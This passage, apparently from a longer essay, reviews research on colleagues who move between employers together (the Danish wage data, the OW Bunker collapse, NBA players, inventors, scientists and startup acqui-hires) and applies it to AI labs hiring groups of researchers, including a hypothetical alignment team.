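Worker fixed effects go further, because they compare the same person's pay after different moves. In the invented example the gap would disappear, since each worker earns the same whether or not a colleague comes too. The Danish premium did not disappear, which is good evidence against the idea that joint movers are simply better workers. But, as with the Wall Street analysts, people may have moved with colleagues when their own careers were improving. Firm fixed effects compare people who work for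 the same employer, which accounts for the possibility that generous firms are more likely to hire groups.

There is still selection on the relationship itself, because colleagues who work well together are more likely to want to move together. The 5.5% therefore probably describes partnerships that were better than average. That is the relevant comparison for a host considering a team whose members all want to come, but it would be a mistake to use the figure to justify pressing a reluctant sixth member to join the other five.

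An ideal experiment would take teams that all wanted to move and randomly assign each one either to join a single employer intact or to have its members split among several similar employers. No team is likely to agree to this, so researchers have to look for events that make it partly random whether colleagues move together.

### A company that collapsed in two days

The sudden collapse of an employer is one such event, because everyone has to leave, including people who would never have resigned. Nowinska used the collapse of OW Bunker, a Danish company that sold fuel to ships. At the end of 2013 it had 622 employees in 30 offices around the world. In November 2014 news broke that the head of a Singapore subsidiary had committed fraud, and two days later the company filed for bankruptcy.

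Nowinska traced 207 of the 230 people who had been directly involved in trading, of whom 185 found new jobs. Many had helped each other look for work, partly through a private Facebook group, and some had negotiated to be hired together. About 70% of those who found jobs joined the same firm as at least one former colleague.

In her conference paper, Nowinska describes the data as 34,040 moves, but that figure counts every possible pair among 185 people twice (185 × 184). In 1,436 of the 17,020 different pairs, or about 8%, both people went to the same firm. The pairs are far from independent because each person's choice of employer affects 184 of them, and Nowinska adjusted her estimates of uncertainty to allow for that. The amount of information in the data is closer to what one would expect from 185 people than from 34,040.

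Two former colleagues were more likely to join the same firm if they had the same nationality, had a similar level of education or had worked in the same office. Pairs of men were more likely to move together and pairs of women less likely, although the result for women was statistically significant under only one of Nowinska's two main ways of calculating standard errors. Pairs of women were also more likely to include someone who had to accept a lower position, which she attributes mainly to discrimination by employers. A simple comparison of people who moved together and people who moved alone after this collapse would therefore partly reflect differences between men and women.

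Some of these joint moves may also have been coincidences. The results came mostly from people who started at the same firm in different months, and Nowinska accepts that not all of them had coordinated. She also counted seven related firms as one employer because their parent company managed the hiring centrally, so two traders who joined branches in different countries could count as having moved together even if they never worked together again. Under a stricter definition that required the same firm and the same city, the gender pattern held for pairs who moved without anyone else.

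A collapse can also affect how employers see the people who leave. According to Strategic Management Society's *After a Multinational Organization Fails*, the OW Bunker traders were in high demand. But Nowinska found that those who had worked closest to the centre of the failure were more likely to end up in lower-level jobs or at lower-status firms. People in the same office were also more likely to move together, so comobility could look harmful in a study of their careers when the cause was where they had worked.

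Nowinska acknowledges that the collapse explains why everyone left but not who moved with whom. A better test would need some colleagues to stay together and others to split up for a reason unrelated to the people themselves, perhaps geography. If one city had a single fuel-trading firm hiring for five jobs, and another had five firms hiring for one job each, colleagues would mostly stay together in the first city and split up in the second. Comparing their later performance would come fairly close to the coin toss, provided the employers in the two cities were otherwise similar.

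### Former teammates who find each other again

Even people who move one at a time are selective about their colleagues. In *Organizations, teams, and job mobility*, Adams, Vergara Hidd and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70,000 civilians who worked in the US Army's acquisition workforce between 2012 and 2020. These employees could apply for vacancies in other teams, much as they could at a private company. Adams and colleagues used monthly records of each person's supervisor to work out who had been on the same team.

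Adams and colleagues found that 34% of moves reunited someone with a former teammate. To estimate how many reunions would happen by chance, they repeatedly reshuffled the moves while keeping fixed how many people each team gained and lost and which occupations people moved between. Fewer than 8% of the reshuffled moves were reunions, so people rejoined former colleagues more than four times as often as they would have by chance. Reunions were more likely if the two had worked together for longer or in a smaller team. The researchers suspect that people often recommend former colleagues for vacancies.

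This supports the suspicion that joint movers have unusually strong working relationships. People who have spent years in a small team probably have the most colleague-specific skill, so they have the most to gain from staying together and are the most likely to do so. The benefit for two colleagues picked at random would presumably be smaller than 5.5%.

Reunions also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If Ana changes jobs in January and Ben follows her in September, a study that requires both to move in the same month will count each as moving alone, even though from September they can use what they know about each other. The "solo" group then includes some people who get the benefit of moving together, so the study underestimates that benefit. For a host, reunions mean that a team can reassemble over a year or two without anyone arranging a lift-out.

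Adams and colleagues did not count moves by two or more people together as reunions, because managers had probably ordered them. They also treated such a move as the end of both the team the people left and the team they joined, because they assumed that so much change in personnel would alter how each team worked. Although this was not a finding, it is a reasonable warning to a host that expects its existing team to carry on as before.

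### Separating the place from the people

Saxton, Campbell and Banerjee (2013), in *Resetting the Shot Clock*, studied National Basketball Association (NBA) players to separate colleague-specific skill, such as knowing when a particular teammate will cut towards the basket, from location-specific skill, such as knowing the coach's plays. Location-specific skill is close to firm-specific skill. Basketball suits the question because players depend heavily on each other and there are detailed records of each player's performance.

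A player who moves alone loses both kinds of skill. One who moves with teammates loses the location-specific kind but keeps part of the colleague-specific kind. Incumbents stay with their team, but some of their teammates change. Comparing these three groups helps show how much each kind of skill matters.

Suppose, hypothetically, that performance drops by 10% among players who move alone and by 6% among otherwise similar players who move with teammates. The 4-point difference would estimate how much performance moving with familiar teammates preserves. The remaining 6 points would combine the effects of losing the old location and losing the teammates who stayed behind, which this comparison can't separate.

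As this reasoning predicts, Saxton and colleagues found that players performed worse after a move, but that the decline was smaller if they moved as a group. Like the Wall Street finding about exploration hires, this shows that moving with colleagues reduces the loss without removing it. It also adds to the Danish evidence because it concerns how people performed rather than what employers agreed to pay them.

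Selection works differently in basketball because NBA teams can usually trade a player without his consent. Players may therefore change teams together without having wanted to, which weakens the worry that only close partners move as a group. But managers still choose whom to trade, and their reasons could affect the comparison, though not necessarily in the same direction. A team might trade two players because they play well only with each other, or add a weaker player to a trade to make the salaries match.

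The skill involved is also easier to re-create than most research routines. The court dimensions, rules and aim of basketball are the same in every city, so two players who have practised a pass can try it in their first game together for a new team. Ana, Ben and Chloe might need months to get permission to run their review, so the location-specific part of their loss could be considerably larger than a player's.

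### What happens to the incumbents

Saxton and colleagues also found that the arrival of a group slowed the improvement of players already on the team. These players did not necessarily get worse, so a host that checked only for a decline among its existing staff might miss the effect.

Lost familiarity is one explanation. Incumbents have to learn to play with several new people at once, and the newcomers may rely on each other instead of learning to play with the incumbents. Another explanation is that teammates share one ball. If two newcomers keep passing to each other, the incumbents take fewer shots, and their statistics may suffer even if they are as skilled as ever and the team scores just as much. A lab's computing time is also limited, so incumbents who publish less after a team arrives may have lost computing time rather than their ability to work together.

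Even a small loss per incumbent can matter, because there are usually more incumbents than newcomers. Suppose a host hires three people together, and each is worth 10 units a year more than if the host had hired them separately. If their arrival also makes each of 12 incumbents worth 3 units less, the host gains 30 units and loses 36. The Danish wage premium would not show this loss, since it covers only the people who moved.

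Familiarity does not always make people cooperate, either. UC Davis' *Can You Go Home Again?* summarizes another NBA study, about players who returned to a former team. Former teammates were even less helpful to a returning player if they had played with him longer and the team had done badly after he left. The researchers suggested that the teammates might still resent his departure. People who know how to work together may not want to, which could matter for an AI researcher who leaves half a team behind and later hopes to work with that half again.

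Incumbents can also respond by leaving. Manroop, Brymer and Hill argue in *Newcomer and Incumbent Exit After Comobility Hiring Events* that people who arrive together should stay longer because they already have ties to each other and a settled way of dividing work. They expect incumbents to be more likely to leave because the group disrupts the ties and arrangements that had kept them there. Both effects should be stronger if the group is larger or brings its leader. They examine these predictions using records of American college football coaches and law firm partners from 2001 to 2018, along with a survey and interviews.

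A new head coach often brings assistants from his last job and replaces the existing ones. Their departures may therefore be dismissals, which are weak evidence about their ties to colleagues. Partners who join a law firm can seldom dismiss the existing partners, so departures there would be better evidence that the group's arrival had made the firm a less attractive place to work. In both settings, a group with a leader may also stay or go together, and ten people who stay for five years because their leader does should be counted as closer to one decision than to ten.

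In the boat-folding experiments, groups often rejected a newcomer's better method unless they shared an identity with the newcomer. If the incumbents most attached to the old method leave and the host replaces them with people the arriving team has chosen, the team's routine could spread without anyone being persuaded. The host would then have adopted the Thursday review but lost people it had probably intended to keep.

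## Scientists and inventors who change employer

Scientists and inventors are a closer comparison for alignment researchers than athletes, accountants or lawyers are, because their results can also take years to produce. Most studies of them use patents and published papers, which show who worked with whom and whose earlier work they built on. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much of a person's output depends on particular collaborators and to find out when a newcomer changes what the new employer works on, both of which affect whether a research agenda survives a move.

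### When a co-inventor dies

People usually stop working with a colleague for a reason, and that reason may itself affect their later output. This selection problem also affects the Danish wage study. *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) avoids most of it by studying collaborations that ended because one of the inventors died at 60 or younger, which seldom has anything to do with how well the team was working. The causes of death were unknown, so some of the deceased may have been ill for years, but the results held when the analysis excluded deceased inventors who had ever claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses.

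Jaravel and colleagues linked American patents to tax records from 1996 to 2012. They paired each of 4,714 inventors who died with a living inventor born in the same year who had filed the same number of patent applications. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the deceased with 13,350 co-inventors of the living counterparts. Suppose average earnings in the first group rise from $170,000 before the death to $180,000 some years later, while in the second group they rise from $170,000 to $187,000. The second group indicates what the first would have earned without the death, so the estimated loss is $7,000.

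The actual loss after eight years was also about $7,000 a year, or 4% of earnings. The survivors' patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Before the death, the two groups had followed similar paths. The gap then opened gradually, partly because turning an idea into a patent application usually takes more than a year.

A loss of 15% is large given that the typical pair had filed only one joint application, about six years before the death. The loss was larger for inventors who had done a larger share of their work with the deceased, or had worked with them for longer or more recently.

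Disruption at the employer can't explain the result. Other inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the deceased patented slightly more afterwards, perhaps because they gained resources or promotions. The survivor's loss was also about as large when one co-inventor worked at a university and the other at a company. A survivor loses one partner but keeps the same equipment, managers and budget, so the loss is a cleaner measure of colleague-specific skill than any comparison of people who changed jobs.

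Most of what the survivors lost was joint work. Their patent applications fell by about 9% on average over the years after the death, but the applications they filed without the deceased fell by only about 3%. By contrast, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that when star life scientists died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publications fell by a lasting 5–10%. According to Jaravel and colleagues, the fall was similar for papers on which the star was not an author. A star apparently supplies ideas that collaborators use in the rest of their work, whereas an ordinary partner is valuable mainly for what the two produce together. If so, former colleagues can still benefit from a star who moves, because they can read her papers, but equal partners have to keep working together to benefit from each other.

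A collaborator may be hard to replace because good matches are rare, or because two people get better at working together over the years. Inventors with many similar specialists nearby found new co-inventors more quickly but lost just as much, which suggests that rare matches are not the main explanation. The loss was also roughly twice as large when four more years had passed since the pair's first joint application. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that shared experience matters more than the initial match, though they did not treat this part of their evidence as causal. For a host, this means that three strangers as able as Ana, Ben and Chloe would need years to become an equivalent team, and that a team formed six months before a lift-out has little shared experience to preserve.

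The effect also depended on seniority. Survivors lost more when the deceased had been in a higher earnings group and did not lose significantly when the deceased had been in a lower one, although those estimates are imprecise. The comparison leaves out people who never appear on a patent, so it does not show that a host can hire a team's leaders and leave the junior members behind. Leaders may miss such people, as the star analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank missed an assistant.

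A colleague who changes employer, unlike one who dies, can still answer a question or write a joint paper if both employers allow it. Jaravel and colleagues interviewed 14 inventors in Silicon Valley, who said that good collaborations often continue across companies. The 15% figure therefore probably overstates what people lose when a colleague goes to another employer, though by less when the move is between AI companies that forbid their staff to discuss unpublished work.

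More importantly, these inventors show the harm done by breaking a partnership, which is only indirect evidence about moving one intact. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, provides more direct evidence by following American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. After the bankruptcies, inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents. But past collaborators were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who moved together became more productive.

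That is a better outcome than for Wall Street analysts who moved with teammates, who showed "no significant decline." Some of the improvement may have come from leaving a failing company that had probably been short of research money. As at OW Bunker, the groups that stayed together were not a random selection, and new employers presumably took the most promising ones.

### Complex work and the choice to leave as a team

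Some research should suffer more than other research when people move separately. Ganco (2013) tested this idea in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, using patents from the American semiconductor industry between 1973 and 2003. He called an invention complex if changing one part affects how well the other parts perform. The industry experts he interviewed said that in complex problems, "everything talks to everything on the chip". In simpler work, engineers can separate the parts and use standard components.

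Ganco measured complexity using the patent office's subject categories. If two categories nearly always appear on the same patents, the components they cover probably depend on each other. The measure correlated reasonably well (0.63) with the experts' ratings of 22 broad areas of technology.

An engineer who knows one part of a complex design is less useful to a rival, because the rival would have to supply matching parts or redesign its own. Ganco expected such engineers to move to rivals less often, and to bring co-inventors when they did. Ganco found that inventors whose work was one standard deviation more complex were 13% less likely to join a rival rather than stay. Among inventors who did join a rival, those whose work was one standard deviation more complex were about 40% more likely to move as part of a team.

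Complex work led more inventors to found start-ups instead. One standard deviation more complexity made inventors 28% more likely to found a company than to join a rival, and founders about 55% more likely to do so with a co-inventor. Ganco gives the example of Gary Burrell and Min Kao, who worked on aircraft navigation at AlliedSignal and realized they could design a satellite navigation device for consumers. AlliedSignal liked the idea but thought it did not suit an aerospace company, so they left and founded Garmin. An established rival might have had the same objection. A new firm has no existing projects to disrupt, just as new Dutch accounting firms had no existing routines to displace.

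An alignment agenda can be complex in Ganco's sense. If Ana changes how the team scores the chatbot's answers, Ben may need to run different repetitions and Chloe may need a different test for chance. A host that hired only Ana would get a scoring method designed for checks that nobody there performs.

However, Ganco observed who left and with whom, and inferred why. His data don't show whether the knowledge worked at the new firm. He also counted a move as a team move only if the inventor patented with the same colleague at both firms, so two people who moved together and then joined different projects would count as having moved alone. Part of the 40% may therefore arise because complex work makes colleagues more likely to keep collaborating after a move, rather than more likely to move together. The finding about founding teams rests on at most 63 observations, so its direction is more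 believable than its size.

### When the host takes up a newcomer's subject

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on. If a company hires an engineer and then begins to cite inventions from her previous employer, it has probably learned something from her. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) used these citations to study engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. They found that knowledge was more likely to pass to the new employer when the firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, or when she worked outside the firm's core areas.

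Their companion paper, *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), follows 28 engineers who left the United States for semiconductor firms in Korea or Taiwan, where they obtained 82 patents that tended to build on their former employers' work. Neither country received any American semiconductor patents in 1983, and host firms with so little research of their own had few established projects to defend against a newcomer's ideas. In 1997 Korea received 386 such patents and Taiwan 267. The engineers' moves can't account for the whole rise, and the sample omits anyone who moved but did not patent in both places.

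A firm can cite a newcomer's old work without changing its own technical direction. Tzabbar (2009), in *When Does Scientist Recruitment Affect Technological Repositioning?*, used 2,643 hires between 1973 and 1999 to study shifts in the technical position of biotechnology firms. Firms that recruited scientists from a distant technical field were more likely to shift. The effect was weaker if one or a few star scientists produced most of the firm's innovations, and strongest in firms with a moderately broad range of technologies. Perhaps a very narrow firm can't make sense of unfamiliar work, while a very broad one can add another subject without changing much else.

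Tzabbar's earlier dissertation, *When does scientist mobility affect search and technological repositioning?* (2005), adds that a newcomer changed the firm's direction less if its research teams were larger, its research was more concentrated, or the newcomer came from a direct competitor. The firm's size and stage of development did not significantly affect the newcomer's influence. Hiring gave a firm quick access to new knowledge, but the effect faded rapidly.

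Several of these conditions are discouraging for an alignment team. The leading AI labs compete directly, and many of their projects involve large groups. If a few famous researchers also set the host's direction, the newcomers have to persuade or work around them. But two labs that sell similar chatbots may have quite different alignment research. A host that has never studied whether its chatbot admits ignorance may learn more from Ana, Ben and Chloe than one that already has a team working on the problem.

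Newcomers had the most influence in conditions close to those of an exploration hire, the kind of hire whose performance suffered longest on Wall Street. A team may therefore find it hard to do good work at the lab whose direction it could change most.

### Whether the host learns or the newcomer carries on

A company can appear to have adopted a new recruit's ideas when she is the only one using them. To tell the difference, Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, checked who at the hiring company cited a recruit's earlier patents. For every 100 of those patents, the company made about 1.4 citations a year before hiring the inventor and about 4 afterwards. After allowing for changes in how often the company cited similar patents, the increase was about 202%.

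Almost half of the increase came from the recruit building on her own earlier work. Only about a third came from people at the firm other than the recruit and her collaborators. Singh and Agrawal expected her share to shrink as her colleagues learned what she knew, but it stayed high for years. This helps explain how a recruit can keep pursuing her old subject even though, as Tzabbar found, her effect on the firm's direction soon fades.

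An alignment agenda that survives this way is still fragile. Ana, Ben and Chloe could spend five productive years on their old problem at the new lab, and their papers would make the lab look committed to it. But if nobody else there had taken it up, the work would end when they left or when a manager reassigned them.

It is also hard to tell whether a newcomer changed the host's plans or the host hired her because it had already changed them. Singh and Agrawal point out that a firm about to enter a field may recruit from that field and study it in other ways at the same time. They compare citations before and after the move, which they accept only partly solves this problem. The same doubt applies to the biotechnology firms, whose managers may have recruited distant scientists to carry out a shift they had already chosen. These studies therefore offer some encouragement to a team whose host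 has already decided to expand alignment research, but much less to a team that hopes to persuade a reluctant host.

Citations also reveal little about routines. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) report in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* that a survey found only about half of the citations between patents reflect any flow of knowledge, partly because patent examiners add many of them. Even a genuine citation shows only that someone used a result, not how they checked it, what they abandoned or who could delay publication. The host's staff might cite every paper by Ana, Ben and Chloe and still review their own experiments as before. They might also adopt the Thursday review without citing anything, since there would be no paper to cite.

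### Scientists who move their laboratories

Life scientists who change universities often have to move a whole laboratory, so their moves can resemble lift-outs. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied 9,483 eminent life scientists in the United States, of whom 2,894 moved between academic institutions at least 50 miles apart. Because a laboratory takes time to move, they treated the effects of a summer move as starting the following year. They mention anecdotal evidence that moving disrupts research, at least temporarily.

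The records in these studies track the scientist who heads the laboratory and don't show how many students, technicians or junior researchers also moved. Nearly everyone may have moved in some cases, and only the professor and some equipment in others. To learn whether a laboratory's routines survived, a researcher would need to know who moved and how the group worked before and after.

The study shows where people used the scientists' ideas. Azoulay and colleagues concentrated on papers published before the move, because a new university can't improve a paper that is already in print. They matched 10,249 of these papers with papers by scientists who didn't move. The two papers in each pair appeared in the same journal in the same year and had similar numbers of citations up to the move.

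After a scientist moved, academics near her new university cited the papers she had written before the move more often, by about seven extra citations a year for every 100 papers, while academics near her old university cited them about as often as before. Citations near the new university had started to rise two years before the move, which suggests that universities partly recruit people whose ideas they have already begun to use. The increase became larger after she arrived, so her presence probably helped as well.

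Inventors near the old university, however, most of them presumably at companies, cited the scientist's earlier patents less after she left. An earlier version of the study, *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (2011), suggests that companies may need more face-to-face contact than academics do to use research.

Product teams at an AI lab may be more like those companies than like academics. After Ana, Ben and Chloe leave, researchers at their old lab can still read and cite their papers. But the chatbot's managers, who used to ask Ana what a result meant for the next release, may stop using the work even though they still have every report. The move would then weaken the agenda's influence on the old lab's products, even if researchers there continued to draw on the papers.

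Other people may also take over the subject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to a star scientist's field after the star died. Former collaborators published less in it, but outsiders published much more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while the star was alive.

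A researcher who moves to a competitor can still defend her approach in public, but she no longer has a say in what her old lab funds. Her departure may therefore let colleagues there try methods she had discouraged. After Ana, Ben and Chloe leave, their old lab might make faster progress in studying whether chatbots admit ignorance, while the three struggle to restart their own work elsewhere. A biologist who changes universities can take her microscopes and freezers with her, but the three would have to leave their old lab's models and computers behind.

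## Technology companies that buy or hire research groups

A company can acquire a research team by buying the team's employer, which is called an acqui-hire when the main purpose is to obtain the employees. Unlike a lift-out, an acqui-hire lets the team keep its tools. But most members have no say in who buys the company, and studies of American startups have found that acquired workers leave much sooner than people who applied for their jobs.

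### A team that did not choose its buyer

Toby Stuart, who studies acquihires at the University of California, Berkeley, defines them broadly. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, he says that purchases made solely to recruit people are small and not very common, but that talent is a principal motive in many other technology deals. Buying a whole team saves the buyer from working out which members were responsible for its success. The startup's founders and early investors usually negotiate the sale. The buyer then offers jobs to the staff, typically with shares that they receive in stages over three or four years, to encourage them to stay.

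Large AI companies have increasingly hired a startup's key people and left a small remnant of the company behind. They do this largely to avoid the attention of competition regulators, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq talent grab* (2025). In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and much of his team from Inflection AI, which remained independent. Such a deal is close to a lift-out that the startup has agreed to.

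Suppose Ana founds a small company to study whether chatbots admit ignorance, and hires Ben and Chloe. If a large lab buys the company, Ana will have negotiated the terms, but Ben and Chloe might not hear about the sale until it is announced publicly. They could still resign, but nobody would have asked whether they wanted to work for the lab, and one of them might have joined Ana to get away from large labs.

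Yahoo bought Dialpad Communications, an internet-calling startup, in 2005. Almost all of the startup's 40 employees joined Yahoo, but more than 70% left within three years, according to *Predictable Exodus* (2019), an early draft of research by J. Daniel Kim. Those who left shared a dislike of a bureaucracy that put procedures ahead of speed. Yahoo eventually closed its internet-calling business.

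### How many leave, and why

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census data to test whether acquired workers leave sooner than ordinary hires. He compared 230,000 employees of about 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011 with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired directly in the same year. He excluded founders because they usually have a say in the acquisition. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar earnings, age and gender. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were only about 15% more likely to leave. *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, Somers's summary of an earlier draft, gives the first-year figure for acquired workers as 33%.

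If three acquired workers each have a 66% chance of staying for a year, and their decisions are independent, there is a 29% chance that all three stay. For three ordinary hires, the chance is 68%. Colleagues often stay or leave together, so the true figure for the acquired workers is probably above 29%, though it can't exceed 66%. Kim's rates also understate how much the original teams shrank, because he excluded the roughly 10% of acquired workers who spent less than two quarters at the buyer. Including them, about 59 of every 100 people at a typical startup would still have been with the buyer a year later.

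The records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals. Kim found no major difference in how often acquired workers and ordinary hires became unemployed after leaving. This is some evidence against widespread dismissals, but it is fairly weak because skilled technology workers can often find another job quickly.

Kim argues that acquisitions put people who like working at startups in a company they would not have picked. To test this, he looked at where employees who had left each startup earlier had gone. If many had joined other startups, the company probably attracted people who prefer them. In the 2019 draft, workers from the quarter of startups whose leavers most often joined other startups were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave the buyer within three years than workers from the quarter where this was least common. The same measure, applied to the previous employers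 of ordinary hires, barely predicted how long those hires stayed. This supports Kim's explanation, because if people who prefer startups simply changed jobs often, the ordinary hires among them should have left early too.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, made a similar comparison using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. They also found that acquired employees left at a much higher rate than similar people the same companies had hired directly. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in critical executive, technical, business development and sales roles. Alignment teams consist largely of technical people with advanced degrees, so they are probably among the harder teams to keep.

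Stuart gives two reasons for the departures. The first, much like Kim's, is that people who chose a small company may not suit a large one. The second is that many employees own shares in their startup and can afford to leave once somebody buys it. One of Kim's results fits the second reason. The highest-paid quarter of acquired workers were especially likely to leave, but only from about two years after the acquisition, perhaps because they were waiting to receive most of their new shares. Money doesn't easily explain why people from the most startup-minded companies left faster, unless those companies also sold for more.

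The two explanations imply different remedies. A host can spread its payments over a longer period to keep someone who would otherwise retire or start a company. If someone dislikes the host's way of working, the same payments may only delay the resignation, and a researcher waiting to be paid before leaving is poorly placed to rebuild a routine.

### Keeping the people without keeping the team

Retention looks much better in deals where the buyer mainly wanted the people. Chatterji and Patro (2014) studied roughly 100 acqui-hires and found that about 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year, according to *Predictable Exodus*. Kim's much larger sample also includes startups bought for a technology or to eliminate a competitor, and those buyers may not have minded losing the staff. His 34% may therefore be too pessimistic for acqui-hires in the strict sense.

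But in the vast majority of Chatterji and Patro's cases, the buyer discontinued the startup's product. Kim infers that buyers spread the engineers across their existing projects. If so, an engineer could count as retained without working with her old colleagues again, which is little better for a research agenda than if she had resigned. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all still work for the lab that bought their company, but on three different products, and nobody would be studying whether chatbots admit ignorance.

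Some conditions seem to help acquired workers stay. In the published version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the retention gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller for people who had been at the startup longer, for teams whose founders remained intact, and for startups that the buyer kept as separate units. A team's routines are also most likely to continue under these conditions. But buyers don't choose at random which startups to keep separate. They may choose the ones they value most, whose staff they would have worked hard to keep anyway.

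Karim, Boyacıoğlu and Özdemir (2023), in *Acqui-hires*, found that buyers tended to keep a team together, inside an existing business unit, if its know-how was disruptive, and to disperse it otherwise. Founders were more likely to leave early when the buyer's treatment of the team didn't suit its know-how, for example when the buyer broke up a team with disruptive know-how. Founders have usually had more say in the sale than anyone else, so a lack of choice can't be the only reason people leave.

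Companies also seem to get better at retaining acquired employees with experience. Among companies that bought several startups, Kim found that each previous purchase was associated with a fall in employee turnover of about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of roughly 60%. The companies apparently learned to keep people after the deal, since they did not get better at avoiding startups that suited them badly. This is encouraging for a team joining a lab that has already absorbed other teams.

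*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) uses an economic model to show that a company may acqui-hire to shut down its main competitor for specialized workers. Such a buyer could consider the deal a success even if it lost all the team's routines.

An agenda that the host will not pursue may also continue elsewhere. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which startup employees founded their own companies. He argued that a new owner may not prioritize these employees' ideas, so they leave to pursue them.

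### Three researchers who kept the same city

AI companies have recently gained groups of researchers both by hiring them away from rivals and by making deals with their employers. In June 2025 Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI's Zurich office. DealStreetAsia's *Meta poaches three OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence team'* describes the team they were to join but not their particular tasks. The three are known for computer vision research, including the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for image-processing systems.

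The three researchers had already moved together once, from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, where they set up the Zurich office in late 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. They stayed at OpenAI for well under a year. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* reports that Beyer said he would stay in Zurich after joining Meta. Moving together twice suggests that the three value working with each other. The press covered their arrival at Meta much more closely than what followed, so it is unclear whether all three are still there and still work as a group.

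### A return to OpenAI that lasted months

Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together in January 2026 from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes Zoph and Metz as cofounders of the startup and Schoenholz as a member of its founding team. Murati dismissed Zoph on the day OpenAI announced the hires, for reasons the two companies dispute.

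Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, and the other two were to report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman took this as a possible sign that the three wanted to do more applied research. They also quote a former OpenAI researcher who suspected that Simo wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. If that was part of the motive, OpenAI could benefit from the hires even if the group didn't last.

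The conditions for this lift-out looked favourable. The three had worked together at the startup, they were returning to an employer they knew, and their leader had direct access to a senior executive, which Groysberg and Abrahams considered the most important factor in a lift-out. But Zoph was leaving again by June, and Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* calls the reasons unexplained. In August, Google hired him as a vice president of research. A Google spokesman said he would bring his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training, two ways of shaping a model's behaviour, to the company's Gemini models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs the same month. Where Schoenholz works now is less clear. The group had therefore lost its leader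 after about five months, and two of its three members were at competing companies after about seven.

After Murati turned down Meta's reported offer of about $1 billion for the company, Meta hired members of the same startup's founding team one by one and had five of them by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). When Metz joined Meta in August, it had already hired more of his former colleagues than OpenAI had. Albergotti (2026) reported in September, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, that one of those colleagues, Tulloch, was about to leave after less than a year.

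### Essential AI and Virtue AI

The chipmaker Nvidia acqui-hired the team behind the startup Essential AI in June 2026. The startup's founder, Ashish Vaswani, is a coauthor of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design most chatbots rely on. Goldman reports in *Nvidia acquires Essential AI team including Transformer coauthor Ashish Vaswani* that Vaswani will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. It is not publicly clear how many of his colleagues joined him, what they do, or whether they are still together.

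Goldman adds that Nvidia also wanted to take the team away from AMD, a rival chipmaker that had invested in Essential AI and whose chips the startup used. Bar-Isaac and colleagues describe a similar motive, though the rival here was a supplier and investor. The case also suggests that a team may not keep all its tools after an acqui-hire. If the team now trains its models on Nvidia's chips, it will have had to change some engineering habits even if nobody has left.

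The case closest to alignment research ended fastest. Meta hired a group from Virtue AI, an AI safety and security startup, in June 2026. About four months later, Meta said it was letting the group go (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). A Meta spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the company's Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety and alignment.

This is only the employer's account, and "work styles" could cover anything from how people test a model to how they behave in meetings. But newcomers who had already adopted Meta's habits would have had little reason to clash with colleagues there. If the account is right, the group may have lost its place because it kept its way of working. A short stay may therefore mean that a team brought its routines but failed to reach a truce, in Nelson and Winter's sense, with the people around it.

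### How long a group has to last

News reports can show roughly how long a group stayed together at its host. This matters because people can't perform a routine together once they no longer work together. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz may have brought shared habits to OpenAI, but they could not have kept them up as a group after June. As with law partners, though, a long stay doesn't show that routines survived. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai could share an office in Zurich for years while following Meta's procedures in all their work.

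These cases also do not show how long groups usually last. Journalists write about famous researchers and sudden departures, so a group of little-known engineers who have worked at one lab since 2024 would not appear among them. AI researchers also change jobs often, whether or not they arrived with colleagues. The Next Web reports researcher retention of 67% at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind, without giving the period. A group that broke up after seven months may therefore have been no less stable than three people OpenAI had hired separately.

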